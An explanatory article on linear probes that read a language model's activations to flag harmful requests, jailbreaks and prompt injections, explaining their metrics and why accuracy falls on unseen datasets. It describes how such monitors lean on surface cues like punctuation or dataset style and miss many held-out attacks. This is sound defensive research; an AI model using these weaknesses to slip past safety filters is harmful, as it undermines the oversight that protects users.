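# How accurately linear probes separate toxic from benign prompts, and why they fall short

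## What a linear probe is and how its accuracy is measured

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes its input from inside another model. In AI safety, that model is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and the probe is meant to separate prompts that ask for something harmful from the rest. While the language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.

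Developers want a filter like this because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not fully work, and checking every conversation with a second language model is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds very little cost because it uses activations the model has already computed.

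Published accuracies for these probes range from above 98% to almost zero, and most of that variation comes from how researchers built the test. Researchers also use "toxic", "unsafe", "malicious" and "harmful" more or less interchangeably for the prompts they want to catch. For a filter, a harmful prompt is one whose dataset label means a model should refuse it, and a benign prompt is one whose label means the model may answer it.

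### From a prompt to activations

Before a language model can process a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The width d is a fixed property of the model: 4,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 5,120 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B), and each layer computes a correction to every token's vector and adds it on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the vector for token t after layer l roughly as follows:

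h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term adds information from earlier tokens. The MLP term comes from a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) that processes each token separately. Engineers call the running total the residual stream, and an activation is usually the d numbers in it for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B produces 32 such activations per token, one for each layer, so a 20-token prompt produces 640.

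To predict the next word well, the model has to encode in its vectors a good deal about what a text is about and what it requests. Probing assumes that these vectors capture the difference between harmful and benign requests in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to detect, even though the model isn't explicitly trained to store harmfulness in a particular place.

To test whether a linear classifier can separate toxic from benign prompts, researchers run a few hundred labelled prompts through the model, save the activations from one layer, and fit the classifier to those vectors. The model's weights stay frozen, so its answers do not change. The fitting adjusts only d + 1 numbers, where d is the length of each vector. Researchers differ in which layer they read. Wang and colleagues mostly use the last one. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, use a layer about two thirds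 of the way through the model. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tries every layer and keeps the one that best ranks a separate set of labelled prompts.

### The score and how researchers fit it

Write x for the activation, w for the list of weights and b for a single offset. The probe's score, and the probability that the sigmoid function makes of it, are

s = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

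p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half.

Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers, and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A prompt with activation (1, 0.5) scores 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.73, so the probe flags the prompt as harmful. A prompt at (0.2, 0.6) scores 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7, a probability of 0.33, so the probe does not flag it. The probe is called linear because the points that score exactly zero form a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in 4,096.

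A change in the activations parallel to the probe's boundary, however large, does not affect the score. If the first prompt moves from (1, 0.5) to (2, 2.5), for example, the same arithmetic still gives a score of 1.0.

The weights come from labelled examples, usually by one of two methods. Logistic regression looks for the weights that make the predicted probabilities best match the labels. Each training prompt has a loss of −ln p if it is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is benign. In the toy model, a harmful prompt at (1, 0.5) would have a loss of about 0.3, and a harmful prompt at (0.2, 0.6), which the probe gets wrong, about 1.1. The procedure adjusts w and b to minimize the total loss. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

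*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes the practical details. Each of the d numbers is first rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one over the training prompts, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values are large. An added penalty then shrinks the weights towards zero.

The difference between class means needs no optimisation. It is the average activation of the harmful training prompts minus the average activation of the benign ones. If the harmful average in the toy model is (1, 0.2) and the benign average is (0.2, 0.6), the difference is (0.8, −0.4), which points the same way as (2, −1). Schwarz scales this vector to length one and scores each prompt by the dot product of its activations with the scaled vector. The method uses only the centres of the two groups, so it can draw a worse boundary than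 logistic regression if the groups have long or lopsided shapes. It also yields no offset, so the cut-off has to be set separately. With either method, the direction of w is the harm direction, along which the probe separates the classes in activation space.

Wang and colleagues use a support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave the widest gap between the classes. In their check on one model, the support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network all reached 99.0% on prompts from the training sources.

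A linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate a few hundred training prompts perfectly, even if their labels are shuffled at random. This is because a flat boundary in d dimensions can split d + 1 points in every possible way, unless the points all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. Tsatsos, for example, fits probes to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a collection of harmful questions and benign ones that sound alarming, in models whose width is 3,584 or more. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that a probe can classify new ones. Keeping the weights small helps against overfitting, but researchers can only tell whether it helped enough by testing the probe on prompts that weren't used to fit it.

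### From many tokens to one score

A prompt has one activation per token at the chosen layer, but a filter must make one decision about the whole prompt. The rule for getting from the many activations to one decision is called pooling.

The simplest rule is to keep only the last token's vector. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can depend on the entire prompt. Wang and colleagues use this rule. David and Fomin append an instruction asking the model to classify the message, then read the activation at the instruction's last token. The main version of the instruction is 29 tokens long. Tsatsos averages the vectors of the last eight tokens. Kramár and colleagues include, as a baseline, a probe that averages over all the prompt's tokens.

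Averaging the activations and scoring the result with a linear probe is the same as scoring every token and averaging the scores, but with a maximum the order matters. Schwarz takes the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens and scores the resulting vector, which may not resemble any activation the model produced. Scoring every token first and then taking the maximum gives the score of the highest-scoring token.

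The mean and maximum of the token scores can give opposite verdicts. Suppose 99 tokens of a long document score −1 each and one token scores +5. The filter passes the document if it uses the mean, −0.94, but flags it if it uses the maximum, 5. The right verdict depends on whether the high-scoring token came from a buried request for a weapon or a question about killing a computer process. Using the maximum also makes false flags more likely as prompts grow longer, because each added token could trigger one.

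Several rules fall in between. One takes the highest value reached by a moving average of the token scores, in which each new score counts for half. Attention probes learn from the data how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe passes the activations through a small neural network and adds up several separate maxima. Attention and MultiMax probes are not strictly linear, though researchers often report them alongside linear ones.

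### Thresholds, error rates and AUC

The filter flags a prompt when its score is above a chosen threshold. Tsatsos uses zero, the natural threshold for logistic regression. Schwarz takes 100 harmful prompts that were not used to fit the probe and sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of their scores, so about 95% of similar prompts should score above it. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on a validation set, with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

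The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Accuracy, the share of all prompts that it gets right, blends the two in proportions that the test set dictates. If a fraction q of the prompts is harmful, then

accuracy = q × TPR + (1 − q) × (1 − FPR)

Accuracy depends heavily on the share of prompts that are toxic. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 prompts that real users typed into a chatbot, and 7.1% of them are labeled toxic. A filter that never flags anything would be about 93% accurate on that dataset.

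If a dataset contains only harmful prompts, q is 1 and accuracy equals the true-positive rate, so a filter that flags everything scores 100%. If it contains only benign prompts, accuracy is one minus the false-positive rate, so a filter that flags nothing scores 100%. Such one-sided datasets are common. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, uses 17 evaluation sets, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones.

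Wang and colleagues trained one probe on Google's Gemma-3-27b-it and reported accuracies of 99.4% on prompts from the training sources, 89.8% on Dolly and 0.0% on HarmBench. Dolly contains only ordinary, benign instructions, so 89.8% means the probe wrongly flagged 10.2% of them. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so 0.0% means they all scored below the threshold and the probe flagged none. This doesn't show that the probe had its labels backwards, as 0% might on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%.

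The usual measure that doesn't depend on a threshold is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three harmful prompts score 3, 2 and 1, and three benign ones score 0.8, 0.5 and −1. Every harmful prompt scores higher than every benign one, so the AUC is 1. But a threshold of zero flags two of the benign prompts along with all three harmful ones, for an accuracy of 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes both errors.

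A high AUC therefore suggests that a good threshold may exist, but doesn't show that anyone has found it. Conversely, error rates at a single threshold only loosely constrain the AUC. Wang and colleagues' results, with no HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of Dolly prompts flagged, are compatible with any AUC between 0 and about 0.90. For live traffic, where benign prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones, many researchers prefer to fix the false-positive rate at a low value such as 1% and report the true-positive rate there.

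AUC needs both malicious and benign prompts, but only four of the 13 benchmarks David and Fomin use contain both. David and Fomin therefore rank each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts, which gives them an AUC for all nine datasets that contain any malicious prompts. The result then also depends on the pool. The same malicious prompts will look easier to detect when compared with recipe requests than with questions from security engineers.

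### What the labels mean

All of these measures compare a probe's verdicts with labels, and under words like "toxic" and "malicious" datasets record at least four different things.

Offensive language is the oldest notion of toxicity. The toxicity label in ToxicChat follows definitions from earlier research on offensive content, and an insult to the chatbot within a geography question would count as toxic. Even on this narrow notion, tools from other settings performed poorly. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 11.7% of the test set prompts that people had labeled toxic. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the difference between social media, where people state their views outright, and chatbots, where toxic content can be hidden in a friendly-sounding question or instruction.

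A request for harmful help need not contain a single rude word. "Please explain how I can get into my neighbour's bank account" is perfectly polite. Two datasets of such requests turn up throughout the research on probes:

- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is a set of 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. (The version in circulation seems to be slightly larger, since Schwarz divides it into parts of 100, 100 and 320.)
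- HarmBench, from the 2024 paper of that name, has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve images, which its makers designed so that most reasonable people would not want a public model to carry them out.

HarmBench also tries to filter out requests that many people would make for good reasons. Its example is a question about how to insert custom DNA into a virus, which plausibly comes from more curious students than attackers.

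A request's text may or may not reveal whether the user has malicious intent. Schwarz writes the correct label as H = h(T, I, C), a function of the request text T, the intent I and the context C, which includes the user's role and authorisation. A probe's only input is the activations the model computes from the text. If a toxicologist and a poisoner type the same question about lethal doses, and nothing else in the conversation differs, the activations are the same, so the probe gives both the same score however well it is fitted.

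Intent labels therefore describe the intent that a prompt's wording expresses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers use a model to classify prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious from the prompt alone. They concede that the result can be subjective, giving "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) addresses this problem by constructing benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same underlying task. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) separate intent from harmful content. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread may receive harassing material without intending any harassment.

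Finally, datasets label jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals using methods such as role-play, fake system messages or strings of odd characters. A jailbreak can accompany a harmful or a harmless request. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) sorts prompts into four classes, with plain and adversarial versions of both harmful and benign requests. ToxicChat also has a separate jailbreaking label, which applies to 1.75% of its prompts. The distinction matters because a classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on six older toxicity datasets caught 37.2% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts but only 5.1% of its jailbreaks.

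Many studies combine several of these into one class. David and Fomin count harmful instructions, jailbreaks and prompt injections (commands hidden in material that the model processes) as malicious. *When Benchmarks Lie* includes prompts aimed at a chatbot instructed to guard a password, which is only a secret in a game, so revealing it would hurt no one. A security product may well be meant to block all of these, but the accuracy figure then averages over tasks that have little in common. Merging categories also creates errors. *CourtGuard* (2026), a framework for applying written safety policies, includes an audit of ToxicChat, which found that reducing the dataset's two labels to one safe-or-unsafe verdict can produce systematic disagreement.

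Annotators can disagree even when they have detailed definitions. Berlin and Swanda gave annotators a long rulebook for each category of harm and had them label 392 HarmBench items. Three annotators failed to agree unanimously on 2.3% of items for hate speech and 30.1% for non-violent crime. They often disagreed because one of them had put an item in a neighbouring category, so a split vote doesn't mean the item is benign. Still, the disagreement suggests that accuracy on such data can vary by a percentage point or two depending on who labelled it.

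Benign prompts usually come from a different source. The most common is *Alpaca*, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions that Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 175 human-written examples. They made it to train a chatbot, not to serve as a counterpart to AdvBench. When researchers train a probe on the two datasets together, each prompt's label matches the dataset it came from, so any consistent difference between the datasets can help the probe predict the label.

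### Historical background

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each of many layers of networks that recognise objects in photographs. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without influencing what they measure. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the raw image to 31% at the last block measured.

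The improvement at later layers puzzled them at first, because a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one. Their explanation was that training rearranges the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. A successful probe thus shows that a property is easy to read off at some layer, but not whether the model uses it.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to harmful requests. They ran 64 instructions from AdvBench and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, through the chatbot Vicuna-13B. They paired each harmful instruction with a benign one, subtracted their activations, and extracted the main direction among the differences, which is closely related to the difference between class means. Using that direction, they classified more than 90% of held-out instructions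 correctly. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added a string of characters that made the model comply with harmful requests in the vast majority of cases. They interpreted this as evidence that the model has a consistent internal concept of harmfulness, although by their own grading of evidence, prediction accuracy shows only a correlation.

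## Tests on prompts from the same sources as the training data

Researchers obtained most of the high accuracies in the literature by mixing a dataset of harmful prompts with a dataset of benign ones, setting aside a random share of the mixture for testing, and fitting a probe to the rest. The probe is therefore tested on new prompts, but its training data includes hundreds of others from the same two datasets.

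Before moving on to harder tests, Wang and colleagues took at most 500 prompts from each of seven harmful and four benign datasets, and held back 20% of each mixture for testing. Accuracy was above 98% in every test, across models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama were hardly any more accurate than probes on the 8-billion one. High accuracy also didn't depend on the model having learned to refuse, since probes on base models, which have had no training as chatbots, scored 99.2% to 99.6%, compared with 99.5% to 99.6% for their chat versions.

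Differences of this size mean very little because the test sets held at most 200 prompts, so scores of 99% and 100% differ by at most two prompts. Even a perfect score on 200 prompts is statistically compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5%.

Other same-source tests gave lower figures. In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a visual tool for studying how jailbreaks work inside a model. They fitted a linear probe at every layer to 3,600 samples from the "attack-enhanced" part of a safety benchmark called SALAD-Bench, and tested the probes on 400 more. Accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. They don't define the harmful and benign labels when describing the probes, but elsewhere the tool colours successful jailbreaks red and failed ones blue. If the probes learned that distinction, both classes consisted of attacks, and the task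 would be a good deal harder than separating requests for bomb-making instructions from requests for recipes.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate. The data for each probe came from only 10 harmful prompts and 10 Alpaca prompts, but included the activations at every token. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average test accuracy was 0.90 and the average AUC about 0.97. With only 20 prompts per probe, these figures presumably count tokens rather than prompts. Tokens from the same prompt have related activations, so if some were in the training set and others in the test set, the test was easier than one on new prompts.

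The 55 probes were also nearly identical. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of their weight vectors. The model may represent scams and hate speech in much the same way, or the shared direction may reflect whatever distinguishes Alpaca from the other datasets, since Alpaca supplied the benign prompts for all 55 probes.

The choice of dataset can matter more than any of this. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, kept the model (Llama-3.1-8B) and the type of probe fixed, and trained and tested on three datasets in turn. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with the true-positive rate:

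F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

A six-layer neural network probe reached an F1 of 99.1% on the plain prompts of WildJailbreak, the dataset released with *WildTeaming at Scale*, but only 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. With that many layers, a lack of capacity is an unlikely reason for the lower scores. BeaverTails labels pairs of questions and answers, and a probe given only the question can't detect whether the answer was harmful. AEGIS 2.0 labels items within one collection of conversations, so a prompt's source is much less predictive of its label than when the toxic prompts come from AdvBench and the benign ones from Alpaca.

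### Layer

Deeper layers usually give better scores, but the gain is small when the data are easy to separate. With prompts from Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, Wang and colleagues got scores of 94.2% to 97.9% at the first layer of three models and 99.5% to 99.9% at the middle and last layers. At the first layer, the last token's vector has taken in information from the rest of the prompt at most once, so these two datasets can be told apart with hardly any processing.

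Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed the harm score through the whole model. At each layer they fitted a direction by linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which takes the difference between class means and corrects it for the spread within each class:

v ∝ S⁻¹ (mean of harmful − mean of benign)

S is a matrix of how much the coordinates vary, separately and together, among prompts with the same label. The score is the cosine of the angle between v and the last token's activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score stayed near zero up to about layer 8. It then rose steadily for harmful prompts, ending above 0.4, and stayed around zero for benign ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt interpret this to mean that the model processes a prompt's wording in earlier layers and its intent in later ones.

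That may be right, but a layer with scores near zero can still contain the information. If harmful prompts had cosines around 0.02 and benign ones around 0.01, with little spread, a threshold at 0.015 would separate them well. Mohammad and Bayazıt's own classifier, a small network that takes seven summary features of the layer-by-layer scores, reached an F1 of 80.4 from the first ten layers alone, 84.2 from the middle third, 84.9 from the last third and 86.3 from all layers. These are averages over eight benchmarks, and most of them weren't used in training, so the figures don't measure same-source accuracy alone. Even with random directions in place of the fitted ones, the classifier scored 77.2.

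The best layer also depends on how the probe pools tokens. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted directions to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in 12 small models, taking the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. The average AUC on new prompts from the same two datasets was 0.992. On an evaluation set that also included other datasets, the layer hardly mattered in three of the four model families, where AUC was above 0.92 from the early layers onward. But in the 24-layer Qwen2.5 models, AUC was below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20 and recovered only near the end.

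Those middle layers still contained the information. When Llorente-Saguer read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt instead, the best layer for the Qwen2.5 chat model was layer 12, in the middle of the trough, with an AUC of 0.991. David and Fomin apply their probes about two thirds of the way through the model, where they consider malicious and benign prompts easiest to separate linearly. In a 24-layer model that is layer 16, which can be a good or poor choice depending on the pooling rule. Trying every layer on a separate validation set takes little compute and avoids the problem.

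### Token position and chat template

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mohammad and Bayazıt got an F1 of 86.3 with the last token, 84.1 with the mean over all tokens and 80.6 with the first token. The order was the same on two other models. The first-token score is surprisingly high for a classifier that had at most the opening word to go on. Opening words may carry some information, but the score is probably high mainly because the F1 average is high even for a classifier with no useful information.

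Using the last token also has a weakness, because in a raw prompt that token can be almost anything. Chat models normally receive prompts inside a template, a fixed wrapper of special tokens that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. With the template, the last token is the same for every prompt and comes right before the model's answer. Variation in the final word then no longer affects which token the probe reads, and the model's activations at that point probably contain the information about the request that is used to answer it.

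Llorente-Saguer measured the effect on four chat models with between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. The fitting method starts from the difference between class means and then adjusts the direction w to increase a smooth version of AUC:

U(w) = average of σ(w · (xᵢ − xⱼ)) over all pairs of a harmful prompt i and a benign prompt j

The sigmoid σ is close to 1 when the harmful prompt scores well above the benign one and close to 0 when it scores well below. At a 1% false alarm rate on benign prompts, last-token probes caught an average of 69.3% of harmful prompts without the template and 90.8% with it. The gain ranged from 14 percentage points for Qwen2.5 to 30 for Qwen3.5. Taking the maximum over the tokens of the raw prompt caught 81.3% on the same models.

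AUC rose only from 0.972 to 0.993, but the share of harmful prompts missed, which matters more for a filter, fell from 31% to 9%. The exact numbers are less certain than they look because the evaluation set had 750 benign prompts, so the 1% threshold depends on the seven or eight that scored highest. The figures also mix same-source and held-out performance, since 300 of the 670 harmful prompts came from datasets that Llorente-Saguer had not used for fitting.

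### Number of examples

A few dozen examples are enough when the two classes are easy to tell apart. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 prompts per class. The direction computed from the difference between class means stopped improving at around 50. The AUC-tuned direction kept improving up to 100, where it caught about 9 percentage points more of the harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, although its AUC was only 0.007 higher.

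The simpler method probably levels off so early because averages can be estimated well from few examples. The random error in a class mean shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. By about 50 prompts, most of the remaining error comes from ignoring the shape of the two groups, which more examples can't fix. A method that accounts for shape, such as LDA, has far more to estimate. For activations of width 4,096, the matrix S in LDA contains over eight million distinct numbers. Mohammad and Bayazıt pull their estimate of S towards a simple standard form, and without that step, F1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 86.3 to 61.3.

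More varied data also needs more examples. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained and tested their classifier on WildGuardMix, a mixture of plain and adversarial prompts. On the Llama model, F1 rose from 79.6 with 100 examples to 84.1 with 1,000 and 85.9 with 10,000. The full training set added only another 0.4. Fifty examples suffice on AdvBench and Alpaca because the prompts in each dataset are so alike, so the early plateau there reflects the data as well as the method.

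### Non-linear probes

On the data of Wang and colleagues, linear probes and neural networks both scored 99.0%. A neural network can draw a curved boundary, but the linear score left almost no room for improvement.

Mohammad and Bayazıt compared five classifiers on the same last-layer activations from four models, with scores further from perfect. Scoring along the LDA direction, a linear method, came first on all four models. For the Llama model it had an F1 of 84.7, against 84.2 for a neural network and 82.9 for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The best and worst classifiers were at most 3.0 points apart on any model. These scores are again averages over eight benchmarks, most of them absent from training, so a loss on one benchmark could hide a gain on another. Still, there is no sign that linear probes make errors mainly because they are linear. Khatri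 and colleagues' network has 12.6 million weights and still scored only in the low eighties on BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0, although without a linear probe tested on the same splits, we can't tell whether the network's size helped.

### Simple cues that also separate the datasets

If a probe scores 99%, it is tempting to conclude that the model has a concept of harm and that the probe has found it. To see whether such a score requires anything so sophisticated, Wang and colleagues trained a much cruder classifier on the same splits. Naive Bayes never looks at a language model's activations. It counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and the benign training prompts and scores a new prompt by

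score = constant + Σ (count of word in prompt) × ln [P(word | harmful) / P(word | benign)]

A word that is ten times as frequent in the harmful prompts as in the benign ones adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to a prompt's score each time it appears. Word order doesn't matter, except in versions that count pairs or triples of neighbouring words. With single words and pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was above 0.95 for most combinations of datasets.

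So for most of these datasets, even a perfect probe could beat a word-count classifier by only a few points. Wang and colleagues take the result as a hint that probes also rely on surface patterns, but two classifiers can agree on nearly every prompt for different reasons. Vocabulary is also a legitimate clue for a filter to use, since people who want to build a bomb tend to mention bombs. Some evidence suggests that probes use more than vocabulary. Tsatsos found that they clearly outperformed word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, though much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set.

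Punctuation is harder to defend as a clue. In the copies of the datasets that Llorente-Saguer used, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts ended in any punctuation mark. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation had an AUC above 0.99. The percentages imply an AUC of 0.9995, because 0.1% of benign prompts tie with the harmful ones and each tie counts as half. A last-token probe on such raw text would take its activations from the full stop itself in every harmful prompt.

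Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before fitting any direction and still got an AUC of 0.992 on AdvBench and Alpaca, so a high score did not require the full stop. But cleaning removes only the differences that somebody has noticed, and the datasets may also differ in length, phrasing and subject. Even a random direction through the activations, with its sign chosen afterwards to suit the data, had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.74, depending on the model. Length may partly explain this, since the maximum over many tokens tends to be larger than the maximum over a few.

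Probes for prompt injection have the same problem. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text length were enough to reach an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation. They then added two kinds of harmless examples to the training data: the same conversations without the injection, and innocent text formatted like an injection. In applications that the probes had seen in training, false alarms on the innocent look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. Only the training data had changed, so the activations already contained a better signal, but the probes could fit the original training data without using it.

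A random split can't show whether a probe has learned to detect harm or only the style of a dataset. It does guard against memorisation, and a high score on the held-back prompts is good evidence that a flat boundary separates the two datasets. But with AdvBench as one class and Alpaca as the other, source and label match in the test set as they did in training, so a perfect detector of harm and a perfect detector of AdvBench's style would both score 100%. There may well be several such features that a probe could use. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to about 0.87. Telling a harm detector from a style detector requires prompts that the two would classify differently, such as harmful requests from a dataset with a different style, or harmless ones rewritten to look like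 AdvBench.

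## Tests on datasets the probe has never seen

The easiest source of such prompts is a dataset that wasn't used to train the probe. A probe that has learned only how AdvBench is written should do badly on harmful requests that other people collected and phrased differently.

Researchers with many datasets can run this test once per dataset, a procedure known as leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Set one dataset aside completely and fit a probe to all the others.
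2. Use that probe to score every prompt in the missing dataset.
3. Put the dataset back, set the next one aside, fit a new probe, and continue until every dataset has had a turn.

Each prompt gets one score, from a probe trained only on other datasets. Ordinary cross-validation follows the same steps but holds out a random share of all the prompts each time, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

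In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity ran both procedures on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets come from the same password-guarding game, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 rounds. The probe was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activation at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets, which means that a random malicious prompt scored below a random benign one 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% of the time in the second.

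The gap appeared on all four models that Fomin tested both ways, ranging from 8.0 to 16.5 points (a point is 0.01 of AUC). AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B. A partial run on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B gave a held-out AUC of 0.910, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter version's.

If anything, these held-out figures are a little too high. Fomin chose each model's layer by its held-out accuracy, which lets the test data influence the probe. An audit also found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset. All the duplicates were benign, so some held-out benign prompts were already in the training data.

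The 0.912 could instead be too low, because it combines scores from 17 different probes. If the probe that scores HarmBench gives lower scores overall than the probe that scores Dolly, HarmBench prompts can rank below Dolly prompts for that reason alone. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, ran a larger version of the test on Llama-3.1-8B, with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. Their linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 in cross-validation. On the seven held-out datasets that contain both classes, it averaged 0.814 when they ranked each dataset separately and 0.796 when they pooled the scores. So mismatched scales lowered the probe's AUC by only about 0.02, and most of the drop came from misranking prompts within a dataset.

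The loss is much larger at a strict threshold. At a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts, the same probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in cross-validation but an average of 38.9% on the seven held-out datasets, even though David and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset. The rate ranged from 0.5% on AgentDojo, a set of attacks on AI agents, to 93.5% on SafeGuard, a prompt-injection benchmark.

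### Which prompts the probes miss

Fomin's results for individual datasets vary just as widely. The table shows some of them for Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt is flagged when its predicted probability of being malicious is above 0.5.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% caught |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% caught |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% caught |
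| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of software tools | 98.9% caught |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% caught |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% caught |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables (5% benign) | 63.1% correct |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 0.4% wrongly flagged |
| Enron | Business emails | 17.4% wrongly flagged |

Only AdvBench and HarmBench consist of plain harmful requests, and their 920 prompts make up less than 2% of the malicious prompts in the collection. BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail supply about half, and Mosscap another fifth, so the AUC of 0.912 mostly measures how well a probe detects injections and password theft. The AdvBench and HarmBench rows, which are 48 points apart, are more informative for a filter meant to stop requests for dangerous help.

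Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare each held-out result with one from a probe trained on the same source. Accuracy on Mosscap was 99.5% when the training data included other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it didn't. On Enron it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so a probe that hadn't been trained on business email flagged about one message in six. On SafeGuard it fell by only 1.2 points. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, but that is unlikely to explain differences of 15 or 20 points.

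The 98.9% on InjecAgent is hard to interpret because its prompts are transcripts of an assistant using software tools, and none of Fomin's benign datasets is made up of such transcripts. A probe that flagged every tool transcript would score just as well. *Latent Undertow* uses a larger collection that includes two benign tool-use datasets, and its linear probe seems to do roughly this. When David and colleagues held out each dataset in turn, the linear probe caught 100% of InjecAgent but also flagged 99.6% of the harmless transcripts in APIGen-MT and 92.7% of those in xLAM. On two of these three datasets, their MultiMax probe instead let most transcripts through, correctly passing 99.9% of xLAM but catching only 6.6% of InjecAgent.

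Results on one model are also a poor guide to results on another. Fomin's probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, and a probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7%.

### Do probes learn to recognise datasets?

*When Benchmarks Lie* attributes the gap mainly to patterns in each dataset that don't hold in others. Eleven of its 17 datasets contain only one class, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset, for example by treating anything that looks like an Enron email as benign.

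Activations contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets each prompt belonged to. Using the last layer's activations, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, or feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept. This autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072, of which about 47 are non-zero for a typical token.

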